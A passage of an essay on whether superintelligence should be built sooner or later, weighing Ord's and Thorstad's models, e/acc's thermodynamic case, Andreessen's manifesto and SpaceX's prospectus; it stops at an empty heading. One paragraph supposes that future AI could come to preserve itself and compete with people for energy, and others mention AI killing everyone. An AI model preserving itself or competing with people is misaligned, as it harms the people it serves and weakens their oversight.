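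The case for haste then rests on the galaxies that move out of reach before anyone gets to them, plus the fuel that stars burn in the meantime. Even if waiting multiplied the value of every galaxy by 10^30, the lost galaxies would be the same share of the total, so a year's delay would still lose about one part in 5 billion.

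## Whether speeding up progress does lasting good

The cosmic arguments for speed depend on distant stars and galaxies, but a more familiar one rests on the benefits of past progress. Science, technology and better values have made people's lives longer, freer and richer, so if humanity were a year further along in all of them, every later generation would be a little better off. If AI can speed up progress in general, that looks like a reason to build it soon.

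Toby Ord describes himself as an advocate of progress but thinks this argument has a gap. His *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) points out that humanity will end one day. Whether an extra year of progress does good overall depends on whether it also brings that end a year closer.

### The future as an area under a curve

Like the video about longtermism, Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* plots the value of human life in each year against time, so the value of the whole future is the area under the curve. This method adds up value across years without discounting later ones, as Bostrom's argument does. It leaves out moral rules that don't concern value, such as those protecting personal freedom.

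Advancing every kind of progress by a year shifts the curve of quality of life over time one year to the left. Suppose quality of life is 1 this year, rises to 10 next year, and stays there until humanity ends 100 years from now.

| | Years at level 1 | Years at level 10 | Total value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advance | 1 | 99 | 991 | |
| A year ahead, and humanity ends on the same date | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | +9 |
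| A year ahead, and humanity ends a year sooner | 0 | 99 | 990 | −1 |

If humanity's end date is fixed, humanity swaps a year at level 1 for a year at level 10. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity skips a year at level 1 and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

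In general, the gain from a small advance is the difference between the final level and today's level, multiplied by the length of the advance. If the end also comes earlier by the same amount, there is instead a loss equal to today's level multiplied by the length of the advance. The shape of the curve between today and the end doesn't affect either result.

The advance still gains 9 or loses 1 if humanity lasts a million years instead of 100. The value of survival, by contrast, grows with the length of the future, which is why Bostrom put safety ahead of speed. Ord adds that speed can do harm even if humanity goes through exactly the same stages of development as before.

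Ord thinks economists have missed this because they often model progress as continuing forever. If progress never ends, there is always more of it to bring forward. This reminds him of a Ponzi scheme, in which each year's people receive the benefits that would have gone to the next year's, and no one ever has to bear the loss.

### What brings humanity to an end

Faster progress would not change the date of the sun's death, or of a collision with an asteroid that nobody could deflect. But if some future technology will destroy whoever invents it, faster progress means it will be invented sooner. Faster progress would also bring forward an ending caused by running out of resources or by the slow decay of institutions. Ord finds both kinds of ending plausible and doesn't try to say which is likelier. He says explicitly that he isn't arguing that progress is bad, and that it may well be better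 than standing still.

The cosmic arguments for speed assume a fixed deadline, since stars burn out and galaxies recede on the same schedule whatever people do. Ord notes that Bostrom's 2003 paper was about a temporary advance, in which civilisation reaches its full size sooner but the stars still burn out at the same time. Such an advance can do good even if humanity eventually destroys itself. Suppose that in the 100-year example the head start has disappeared by year 50, because technology is at the level it would have reached anyway. The end then comes at the same time as it would have without the advance, and the gain is still 9.

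This version should appeal to defenders of speed, because they no longer need to know how humanity will end. It fails if the dangerous invention arrives while the head start lasts, which is what worries people who think superintelligence may be that invention.

Ord mentions another exception, which applies if the danger comes from spending time at the present stage of development. Moving on sooner would then avoid some of it. In a 1,000-year version of the example, the present stage might carry a 1 percent chance that humanity dies out at the end of this year. Skipping the year would then raise the expected total from 9,891 to 9,990, even if humanity's eventual end also came a year earlier. That gain of 99 is eleven times the gain from an ordinary advance. But hurrying doesn't avoid a danger that comes from taking the next step, such as switching on a badly designed superintelligence.

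Skipping a year is also an improvement if the year would have been bad. Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good in human life could favour faster progress for that reason, provided that progress will end factory farming. Few advocates of progress think the present is that bad.

### How defenders of progress reply

One reply is that speeding up progress can be worthwhile even if nobody knows how humanity will end, because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. In the example, the advance is worth 10p − 1 in expectation, where p is the probability that the date of the end is fixed. It therefore does good on average if p is above 10 percent, and at 50 percent the expected gain is 4. If life at the end is a billion times as valuable as life today, any chance of a fixed date above one in a billion is enough. Ord himself considers this a promising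 way to rescue the case for progress.

It is a good reply to the puzzle as he states it, but it assumes that going faster doesn't change the probability of surviving long enough to reach the good years. If the future lasts 1,000 years and is worth about 10,000 in total, an extra existential risk of 0.04 percentage points would cancel an expected gain of 4. So the reply works for kinds of progress that are nearly harmless, and the dispute is about whether AI is one of them.

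The blog post *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues instead that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably young, badly governed and confined to a small region, and so never achieved much. Most of the value would then be in worlds where humanity lasts until something external ends it, so the post concludes that people should act as though they live in one. It acknowledges that this reasoning fails if self-destruction is, say, 15 times as likely and the longer-lasting worlds are only 10 times as valuable.

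On Ord's formulas, though, whether an advance is a good bet depends on how high the quality of life eventually rises in the world that doesn't destroy itself, rather than on the total value of each kind of world. An advance in a self-destructive world loses one year at today's level, however little that world would have achieved later. At odds of 15 to 1 in favour of self-destruction, the advance is a bad bet if life ends up 10 times as good as today (a gain of 9 against 15 times a loss of 1), but a good one if life ends up 100 times as good. The post also concedes that hurrying could make self-destruction more likely, which is the more serious problem.

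Defenders of progress can also discount the future. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the advance in the 100-year example gains about 5 instead of losing 1, because all the good years arrive sooner. Ord answers that progress would then be good only because society neglects the people who eventually bear the loss. He finds this troubling and doubts that this is the endorsement champions of progress want.

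Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that growth can itself lower existential risk. If so, progress would be good because it makes the future longer, whereas the original argument was that it makes each year better.

### Arriving sooner or ending up somewhere better

Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, distinguishes speeding up development, which brings the same future sooner, from what he calls trajectory changes, which lead to a different future. Preventing extinction is a trajectory change, and so is improving a civilisation's values shortly before they become fixed for millions of years. Beckstead puts ordinary short-run good, such as curing a child's blindness, in a separate category, proximate benefits.

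Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism relies mainly on changing which future humanity reaches, with preventing extinction as a leading example. It doesn't need the claim that humanity should reach the same future earlier.

A single AI system might cure a disease ten years early, speed up the rest of science, and permanently change who holds power. The cure is a good reason to want the system, but it isn't evidence about whether the change in power would be good. Anyone arguing for building AI sooner has to specify which of these effects their argument relies on.

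Some people expect AI to make progress permanently faster, which would be more than a head start of a fixed length. Ord models this as squeezing the curve sideways. With a permanent 1 percent speed-up, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. In the 1,000-year example, this gains only about 0.09 if humanity's end date is fixed, because life is at level 10 nearly all the time. If humanity runs through the same history faster and ends sooner, it loses 99. Speeding up does better in this calculation if life keeps improving until the end.

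Most apparent speed-ups may really be advances, because someone else would have made the same breakthrough later. Ord gives the example of agriculture, which people invented independently in at least five parts of the world. Whoever started first made it happen sooner, but it would have happened anyway. The same is probably true of AI, as long as several developers are close to building the same thing. The first to finish changes when it arrives but probably not the long-run pace of progress.

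AI is also only one kind of progress, while in Ord's basic calculation everything advances together, including moral norms and institutions. If advancing everything does harm but advancing some parts does good, advancing the rest must do even more harm. Ord suspects that technological and economic progress is more likely to be harmful than moral or institutional progress, since only the first kind made nuclear weapons and climate change possible. A defender of AI can accept this reasoning and reply that AI is one of the good parts, but they would need evidence about AI in particular, because the historical record of progress as a whole wouldn't show whether it is.

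### If the danger never goes away

The case for caution also depends on the long future expected to follow survival, which is why survival has seemed enormously valuable so far. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks how valuable survival is if the danger stays high.

In his simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 percent, the expected value of the future is four centuries. Removing this century's risk raises that to only five, because later centuries are still just as dangerous. So reducing this century's risk alone can't be worth more than one extra century. Halving it is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1.

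A high risk that persists makes humanity's future short, so there is less to save. This is a problem for people who argue that reducing the risk has astronomical value because humanity is in great danger.

Thorstad checks whether growth changes the result. Suppose people reduce this century's risk from 20 percent to 18 percent. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the reduction is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the reduction is worth 4.5 times the present century. If it grows with the cube, as might happen if humanity spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, the reduction is worth about 60 times the present century. These are large benefits, but they are far smaller than the figures that usually appear in arguments about the cosmic endowment. Without growth, even cutting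 the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

The result changes if humanity is in a short "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, after which the risk falls and stays low. The table gives the value of the same cut in risk, from 20 percent to 18, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
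|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

A small cut in existential risk now has astronomical value only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is very low. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, humanity almost certainly won't survive it, and the cut hardly changes that.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting a large fall in existential risk. One is that humanity will become wiser, but its proponents give few details. He takes greater political unity as an example. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people acted for everyone, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to reduce existential risk, and he thinks the required fall is far larger than that could produce.

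Another hope is that humanity will settle other planets. This would protect it from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts natural risk this century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligence that could take over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they are thousands of years in the future.

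Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. This omission matters greatly for the debate about AI, because many people who fear superintelligence see it as a single danger that will lead to either ruin or lasting safety. If they are right, both of Thorstad's conditions hold, and reducing that danger is extremely valuable. If advanced AI instead brings one new danger after another, his objection applies in full.

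### If the effects fade

Even if humanity has a long future, people today may not be able to influence it predictably. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) tests this by comparing spending $1 million on global health programmes, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing existential risk.

Tarsney chooses numbers that are mostly unfavourable to longtermism. He supposes that if everyone on Earth spent a thousand years working solely on human survival, they would raise the probability of humanity surviving that long by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the probability by about two in 100 trillion.

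He then allows for later events that cancel the benefit. A second catastrophe could destroy the civilisation the money helped save, or another intelligent species could have taken humanity's place, so that human extinction would have mattered less. If such events happen at a constant rate r per year, the probability that the benefit remains after t years is e^(−rt), so r works like a discount rate.

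If humanity eventually spreads through space, reducing existential risk beats global health as long as these events happen less than about once in 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, the threshold is an extremely demanding once in about 83 million years, but that result depends heavily on pessimistic inputs. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion improvement in survival, and the solar system eventually supports 100 times as much value as today, the threshold is once in about 170 years.

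Uncertainty further strengthens the case for longtermism. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give space settlement less than a one-in-a-thousand chance, or to give less than that to the possibility that, in a spacefaring future, cancelling events happen at most once in a million years. Those two probabilities are enough to make reducing existential risk about 47 times as good as global health. But almost all of this value comes from very unlikely scenarios. Tarsney concludes that the challenge is serious but probably not fatal, and that people who distrust tiny probabilities of vast payoffs have a reason to hesitate.

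A policy on AI could have a much larger effect than a $1 million grant. One that lowered existential risk by one percentage point would have 500 billion times the effect Tarsney assumes for the grant, though it would also cost far more. The policy's probability of making a difference would then no longer be tiny, but anyone who justifies it by the cosmic endowment is still relying on humanity settling the galaxy, and the probability of that may be tiny.

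### Do these objections favour speed?

Neither Thorstad nor Tarsney argues for faster AI. Tarsney leaves speeding up development out of his models because being a year ahead isn't a lasting state the way survival is. But persistent danger reduces the value of speed as well as caution. In Thorstad's simplest model, where every century is equally good, being a year ahead adds no value.

Now suppose that the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, and that the risk stays at 20 percent per century however fast humanity develops. Under these assumptions, which combine Ord's advance with Thorstad's growth model, being a year ahead is worth about four years of life at today's level. A one-year delay loses as much, and cutting this century's risk from 20 percent to 19.84 percent would make up for it.

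Expecting the danger to persist strengthens the case for speed. By Bostrom's reasoning, if the future lasts a billion years, reducing existential risk by one in a billion is enough to justify a year's delay. If the danger persists, the reduction has to be more than a million times as large, so someone who expects this can't defend a pause by saying that even the slightest reduction in risk would justify it.

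The required reduction in risk is still modest if AI is as dangerous as many advocates of caution believe. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify delaying all progress by about six years. A pause in AI alone would lose less progress if the rest of science continued, but it would still be a net loss if it did not make AI safer.

If the danger does end soon, both speed and caution become far more valuable. In Thorstad's example, humanity faces a 20 percent risk per century for two centuries, then 0.1 percent per century. Ending the dangerous period a century early is worth about 159 centuries, and removing one century's risk completely is worth about 160. Some people want superintelligence soon because they think it would make humanity safe, while others want to wait because its arrival must go well. Both groups therefore rely on the hope of lasting safety afterwards, but they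 disagree about how much of the danger comes from building it.

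## Effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement begun in 2022 whose members want to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. Its founders wanted to base the case for speed on physics, whereas the arguments about unused stars and general progress treat speed as a means to more and better lives.

The best known of them is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who posted on Twitter as "Beff Jezos" while working at Google. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism. In July 2026, Verdon told the physicist Steve Hsu on Hsu's podcast, Manifold, that fear of AI was the only ideology around when he came to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that he had wanted a counterweight. He called Beff Jezos an "instrumental character" and said he had deliberately taken the position furthest from the prevailing one. It would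 therefore be unfair to treat every slogan from those years as his considered view, but in 2022 he and another pseudonymous poster, bayeslord, also set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

### From thermodynamics to the "will of the universe"

The notes are a quickly assembled list of points. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Life began through "dissipative adaptation", an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. Matter rearranges itself so that it extracts energy from its surroundings, and uses the energy to preserve and copy itself.
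2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).
3. Evolution is a special case of this, because things that copy themselves use up energy faster. So is intelligence, which helps living things find resources.
4. States and companies are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources in much the same way. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
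5. A system like this adapts faster the more variety it contains. Regulators reduce the variety, and they can't understand such a complex system well enough to steer it.
6. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. That means letting the market develop AI, moving intelligence out of biological bodies, and going beyond the solar system, where most of the free energy is.

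The physics runs out early. England's work is real science, but the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of both e/acc and longtermism, calls it "highly speculative" in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* and doubts that Verdon has understood it. The trouble begins at the second step, which Verdon and bayeslord base on a theorem associated with the physicists Jarzynski and Crooks. In simplified form, it compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

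P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(S/k)

Here S is the entropy the process produces and k is a physical constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore extremely unlikely to reverse. The theorem explains why the ashes of a burnt house never turn back into a house, but it doesn't imply that most houses will burn down. How likely a fire is to start depends on other things, such as whether anyone has left the stove on. So the theorem alone can't show that the universe favours whichever future uses the most energy.

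The third and fourth steps are analogies. Companies compete, and the useless ones often fail, but thermodynamics doesn't show whether markets work better than governments. Torres points out that England doesn't apply the theory to economics. Verdon and bayeslord also count states among the meta-organisms, so by their reasoning a state that regulates AI and survives would be as much a product of thermodynamics as a company that builds AI.

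For the fifth step they cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. This works because unfit organisms die out and leave the others alive. Start-ups are similar, since one bankruptcy doesn't destroy the rest of the economy. But if one badly designed superintelligence killed everyone, the successful experiments would end along with the failed one.

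The sixth step moves from describing the world to saying what people should do. Torres says that any philosophy undergraduate would recognise the fallacy of inferring what ought to happen from what does happen. A reader who commented on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's treatable cancer because it is the will of the universe that her body should feed the soil. Verdon and bayeslord also change a term, since matter turns free energy into entropy in the second step, but by the end civilisation turns free energy into "utility". Utility means something worth having and isn't a quantity in thermodynamics, so the value in the conclusion doesn't come from physics.

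It is also unclear why anyone should have to promote acceleration. Nobody has a duty to bring about something inevitable, and if people can stop acceleration, they need a reason beyond the laws of physics to decide whether they should. Verdon's answer in 2026 appeals more to prudence than to duty. He told Hsu that people can't stop progress but can avoid harming themselves, and that those who refuse to adapt will die out, which he sums up as "accelerate or die". This is sensible advice for someone who wants to survive, provided that acceleration does help people survive.

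### Energy or welfare

The notes cite neither Bostrom nor astronomical waste, and they mention effective altruism only to criticise its "anti-AGI factions" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). Verdon and bayeslord share Bostrom's interest in unused energy, but they reached their similar-looking view through different reasoning, not by misreading him.

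Bostrom cares about the energy in starlight because it could support good lives, whereas Verdon measures progress by energy use itself, on the Kardashev scale. A Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II all the energy of its star, and a Type III all the energy of its galaxy.

Imagine a galaxy full of machines that capture the light of every star and feel nothing. On the Kardashev scale, this would be a triumph. For Bostrom, replacing people with unconscious machines would be an existential catastrophe. Verdon and bayeslord do address this case. They expect consciousness to emerge in any sufficiently advanced intelligence, and "zombie" intelligences to lose out to conscious ones. If they are right, the two goals would lead to the same place, at least here. But this is a prediction, and the notes offer hardly any argument for it. (Whether conscious machines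 would be acceptable heirs to humanity is a further dispute.)

Verdon has since defended the energy measure more fully on Manifold, where he argued that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to survive, that suffering isn't "an objective thing" in physics, and that people who try to maximise pleasure will end up with slot machines, drugs and TikTok. This is a reasonable objection to valuing only pleasure, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom's 2003 argument, which isn't limited to pleasure.

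Energy use has a similar weakness as a measure of good, since a heater left on in an empty house uses energy without benefiting anyone. Verdon partly avoids this by counting only energy that sustains civilisation or helps it grow. He also multiplies the energy by the intelligence that each watt produces, and calls the result, civilisation's total intelligence, "the ultimate good". (His company, Extropic, designs computer chips that he hopes will produce 10,000 times more intelligence per watt.) But elsewhere in the same interview, he wants to maximise civilisation's "coherence time", which is roughly how long it lasts.

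These goals can conflict. Wanting civilisation to capture as much energy as possible soon is an obvious reason to hurry. But someone who wants it to last as long as possible should be very worried about anything that might end it, and so is close to accepting Bostrom's maxim. They could favour speed only if they thought that AI was nearly harmless or that delay was more dangerous.

### Andreessen's manifesto

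In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) makes a case for speed that focuses much more on people. He argues that societies "grow or die" and that technology is the only source of growth that can continue forever. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that inventors capture only about 2 percent of the value their technology creates, while everyone else gets the rest. He thinks that with enough energy and intelligence, the population could easily reach 50 billion, and go far beyond that once people settle other planets. In place of citations, he lists "patron saints", starting with Beff Jezos and bayeslord.

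Unlike the e/acc notes, Andreessen's manifesto says that humans will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". His opponents dispute whether this would be true of superintelligence, as it may be of cars and microchips, and he doesn't argue that it would.

The phrase "existential risk" appears once in the manifesto, in a list of names for what Andreessen calls a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. The list also includes "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He doesn't refer to any longtermist work. Warnings about existential risk could be demoralising and still be correct, and he gives no reason to think they are false.

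Andreessen gives a similar warning himself, writing that societies without growth face "degradation, collapse, and ultimately death". This resembles the class of existential catastrophe that Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, except that Andreessen doesn't explain why the stagnation would be permanent. Torres thinks Andreessen worries about existential risk as much as any longtermist does, but that the risk he has in mind is the people who want to slow AI down.

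### Is slowing AI "a form of murder"?

The manifesto's most quoted claim is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths are "a form of murder" if an AI that was stopped from existing could have prevented them. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* took this to mean that impeding AI in any way is murder. Andreessen applies the word only to the deaths that AI would have prevented, but the difference is small because he thinks every slowdown causes some.

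Andreessen says AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He doesn't estimate how many people it would save, or when.

Car crashes are probably Andreessen's best example of deaths that AI could prevent. A regulator who keeps a safer driving system off the road for no good reason does cause deaths. But a car doesn't need superintelligence to drive itself, so governments could pause work on the most powerful general models and let work on self-driving cars continue. AI might increase or reduce deaths from pandemics, because a system that helps scientists design a vaccine might also help someone design a virus. Friendly fire is a rare cause of death, and an army with better AI would presumably also become better at killing its enemies.

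The argument would be stronger if it relied on medicine, which Andreessen mentions only in general terms. Most people die of disease, and a cure that arrives ten years late can't help anyone who died in the meantime. Andreessen is right that delay can lead to preventable deaths, and defenders of caution are wrong when they write as though it would only reduce profits.

He leaves out the possibility that AI itself will kill people. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, so that a one-year delay would lead to a million deaths. If the delay reduces the chance of AI killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive by more than one in 8,000, it prevents more deaths than it causes, even without counting future generations. A fuller model would compare years of life instead of numbers of deaths and might well give a different answer, but it would still have to include the deaths AI might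 cause.

Nordhaus's figure also leaves out the risk of catastrophe. It gives a reason to think that a delay would hurt the public as well as investors, but it is an average over past technologies, none of which caused human extinction. If AI caused a catastrophe, the public would bear nearly all of the harm too.

"Murder" is also the wrong word. Murderers intend to kill, but someone who delays a technology because it might be dangerous is trying to prevent deaths. If every failure to prevent a death were murder, an investor who funded a video game instead of a malaria vaccine would be guilty of it. And if the word covers reckless decisions that lead to deaths, it applies to a reckless AI launch at least as well as to a pause.

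Torres connects the claim to Extropianism, a libertarian movement of the 1980s and 1990s that hoped to transform humanity through technology. Extropians proposed a "proactionary principle", under which anyone deciding whether to allow a new technology should consider the harm that might result from not having it. That is a good principle, but Andreessen's version considers only that harm.

### Do the two camps share one vision?

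Torres wrote the Truthdig article in late 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Many journalists described the episode as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. Torres thinks this makes the two groups look further apart than they are. On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres would place them an inch apart and both about three feet from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms and worker exploitation.

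Torres lists many similarities:

- Both groups want civilisation to spread through space and use far more energy. Verdon wants to climb the Kardashev scale, and Ord, in *The Precipice*, suggests adding a fourth type of civilisation that would use the energy of the whole universe.
- Both want a large population. William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, writes that if future people are well off enough, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good.
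- Both fear stagnation. MacAskill thinks it could raise the risk of extinction, and Verdon considers it "far more dangerous than growth".
- Both accept that machines could carry civilisation forward, as long as the machines are conscious.
- Both say they want to reduce existential risk, though Verdon is concerned with life as a whole more than with humans in particular.

According to Torres, effective accelerationists and longtermists disagree mainly about the size of the danger. Verdon put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero", while many longtermists think it is high. They also disagree about whether governments should step in. Torres considers this a family dispute and regards both sides as dangerous.

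People worried about AI risk and supporters of e/acc have both acknowledged some common ground. When someone on Twitter asked whether there was an e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that the usual word for such a person is "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, described himself as "basically e/acc" on everything except the attempt to build human-level AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up AI, but later changed his mind. Verdon, on the e/acc side, said that effective altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things" but are optimising for different things, and that stories of AI doom are fictitious.

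Torres is convincing that the two camps picture a similar future, and a reader who finds that future repellent has good reason to group them together. But by placing them an inch apart, Torres's map gives too little weight to their disagreement about risk. Two doctors may agree about what a healthy patient looks like, but it still matters to the patient if one thinks the proposed drug is safe and the other thinks it is lethal.

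The difference between the goals of effective accelerationism and longtermism also matters. Torres suggests that using as much energy as possible might be the best way to create what longtermists value. But the two goals would align only by coincidence, and they would not align in a galaxy of unconscious machines, which could use vast amounts of energy without creating what longtermists value.

Even if Torres is right that the two camps have the same goal, Verdon's conclusion doesn't follow from a "near zero" risk. By Bostrom's reasoning, if the future could last a billion years and AI has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it, a delay of up to about 1,000 years would be worthwhile if it removed the danger. Someone who shares the longtermist vision can favour speed only by claiming that the risk is practically zero or that delay wouldn't reduce it. In 2026 Verdon relies increasingly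 on the second claim.

### What Verdon and Andreessen argue in 2026

Verdon still appeals to opportunity cost. He told Hsu on Manifold that nobody can even estimate what humanity would lose by "killing AI in the womb", because AI produces other technologies and can improve itself. He may be right, but nobody can precisely estimate the losses from a catastrophe either.

Verdon now spends more time on the danger of concentrated power. He argues that controlling AI everywhere would require a world government, which would put the top laboratories under its authority and tell everyone else that they couldn't be trusted with the technology. In his view, this government would then use the only powerful AI to manipulate the population, and democracy would become an illusion. He says he would rather die than let this happen. He wants many people to own powerful AI, with no country or company far ahead,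 and recommends open-source development as one way to get there.

Verdon's warning about a tyrannical world government is the strongest part of his case. It concerns existential risk in Bostrom's sense, because a worldwide tyranny that never ended would permanently curtail humanity's potential even if nobody died. Advocates of a global pause need to explain how they would enforce it without creating a government like that.

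But the argument is about who controls AI, not how soon it arrives. A fast race can also leave one company far ahead of everyone else. Verdon himself fears that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is close to building a single dominant AI, and it would have done so without any pause. Spreading the technology widely is also dangerous if a small group could use it to kill large numbers of people. Verdon replies that the best defence against a harmful AI is a better AI. This works if defence is about as easy as attack, which probably varies by type of weapon.

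Hsu put a more moderate view to Verdon, that society should allow as much experimentation as possible but reduce the risk of the very worst outcomes. Verdon replied that this trade is impossible, because great breakthroughs come from the same extremes as great disasters. He cited San Francisco's start-ups as evidence of the benefits of variety. Start-ups are an odd example, because their investors are already protected from the worst outcomes. Investors can lose only the money they put in, while their possible gain has no limit, which is why venture capital can support so much variety.

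Verdon also warns of "hyperstition", the idea that beliefs about the future help make themselves true. He argues that people who obsess over AI doom make it more likely, and that their vivid descriptions of human-level AI persuaded company leaders that it was worth building. The historical claim is plausible, but the argument is a poor general rule about danger, since engineers who spent their careers thinking about plane crashes have made flying much safer.

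Verdon argues from physics that systems good at preserving themselves will spread, but he reassures Hsu that current AI has "little to no interest" in preserving itself, because it starts up, does some work and shuts down. He grants that this could change, and if it does, his own theory gives a reason to expect machines that compete with people for energy. He hopes, perhaps reasonably, that people and machines can live in symbiosis, with markets to align their interests, but the laws of thermodynamics don't guarantee this. He also thinks that people who threaten to bomb data centres would turn the machines into enemies.

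He has softened somewhat on regulation. He used to favour pure decentralisation and now thinks a balance is important. He thinks some rules for AI might eventually make sense, but he dislikes all the current proposals and wants no rules for now.

Andreessen's position seems to have changed less. On 1 January 2026 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, reposted the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answer listeners' questions about the manifesto, introducing it as a challenge to pessimism about technology. The repost shows that the firm still stands by the manifesto, but it adds nothing to the argument about deaths.

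### The "light of consciousness" in a share offering

The cosmic language has also moved from blog posts into corporate documents. In February 2026 Elon Musk merged his AI company, xAI, into his rocket company, SpaceX. In his announcement, quoted in Fortune (2026), he described the joint mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun" and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". Torres had already noted versions of the second phrase in both camps. Verdon used it to describe e/acc, and Musk, who has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", has used it for years. Readers therefore cannot tell from the phrase whether a speaker wants to speed up AI development or slow it down.

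Four months later, the phrase was part of the mission statement in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale. The company said it hoped to propel humanity to Kardashev Type II, which would mean using roughly 30 trillion times as much power as the world does now. It expected this expansion to help safeguard humanity's future "against existential risk". Verdon told Hsu that Musk's pitch was "straight up e/acc gospel".

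SpaceX does argue for speed in the prospectus. It says the arrival of AI "intensifies the urgency of our mission", because AI needs more electricity than power grids on Earth can comfortably supply. American electricity generation grew by only 0.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2023, while solar panels in orbit can collect more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground. SpaceX therefore plans to launch satellites that run AI, starting as early as 2028. This is mainly a business case for moving data centres into space. SpaceX takes the growth of AI as given and doesn't try to show that humanity would be better off with superintelligence sooner.

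In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) links SpaceX's pitch to the belief that superintelligence could solve all of humanity's problems, which would make building it as quickly as possible a moral imperative. Some people in the industry do believe this, but in the prospectus's summary of its mission, SpaceX makes the weaker claim that AI will speed up space exploration and improve life on Earth. The company also had a financial reason to sound urgent. In 2025 it spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings for AI, more than three times what it spent on those for its rocket business, and the AI division lost $6.4 billion.

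The existential risk SpaceX describes to investors is living on only one planet. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* quotes the prospectus, which calls this "a single point of failure", and the company adds that it doesn't want humans to go the way of the dinosaurs. This is a good reason to settle Mars eventually, but a weak reason to hurry with AI, because Ord's estimate of natural risk is so low.

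## The argument from people who die during a delay

The last section of *Astronomical Waste* gives some people a reason to hurry. Bostrom switches there from the impersonal view to a person-affecting one, on which extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people already alive.

How bad sudden extinction would be for people alive today depends on what they would otherwise have lived to see. If they can expect only ordinary lives, each loses about 40 years, which Bostrom thought comparable to the harm done by poverty, hunger and disease. But because people have forecast technology so badly, he thought it overconfident to put the chance that anyone now alive will enjoy the settlement of space below about 1 percent. The benefits might be enormous, since a civilisation that could settle the stars could probably also lengthen lives and enlarge minds. Extra money alone does little for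 someone who is already comfortable. He noted that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than people with far less. If longer lives meant a billion good years, a 1 percent chance of them would be worth 10 million years in expectation.

Bostrom argued that a person-affecting utilitarian then has two equally important goals, the survival of humanity and the survival of the people now alive. He wrote that the second goal "should lead her to emphasize speed of technological development", since only new technology could keep those people alive long enough. He didn't say how much danger she should accept in exchange for speed.

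Twenty-three years later, Bostrom (2026) calculated in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He left out the cosmic endowment and weighed their chance of gaining medicine that cures disease and reverses ageing against the risk of losing the rest of an ordinary life.

Like wolajacy, Bostrom writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", meaning that everyone now alive will eventually die. About 170,000 people die every day. Andreessen bases his charge of murder on the same deaths, but Bostrom also counts the people AI might kill. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation might kill the patient, but the patient will certainly die without it.

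### Launch now or never

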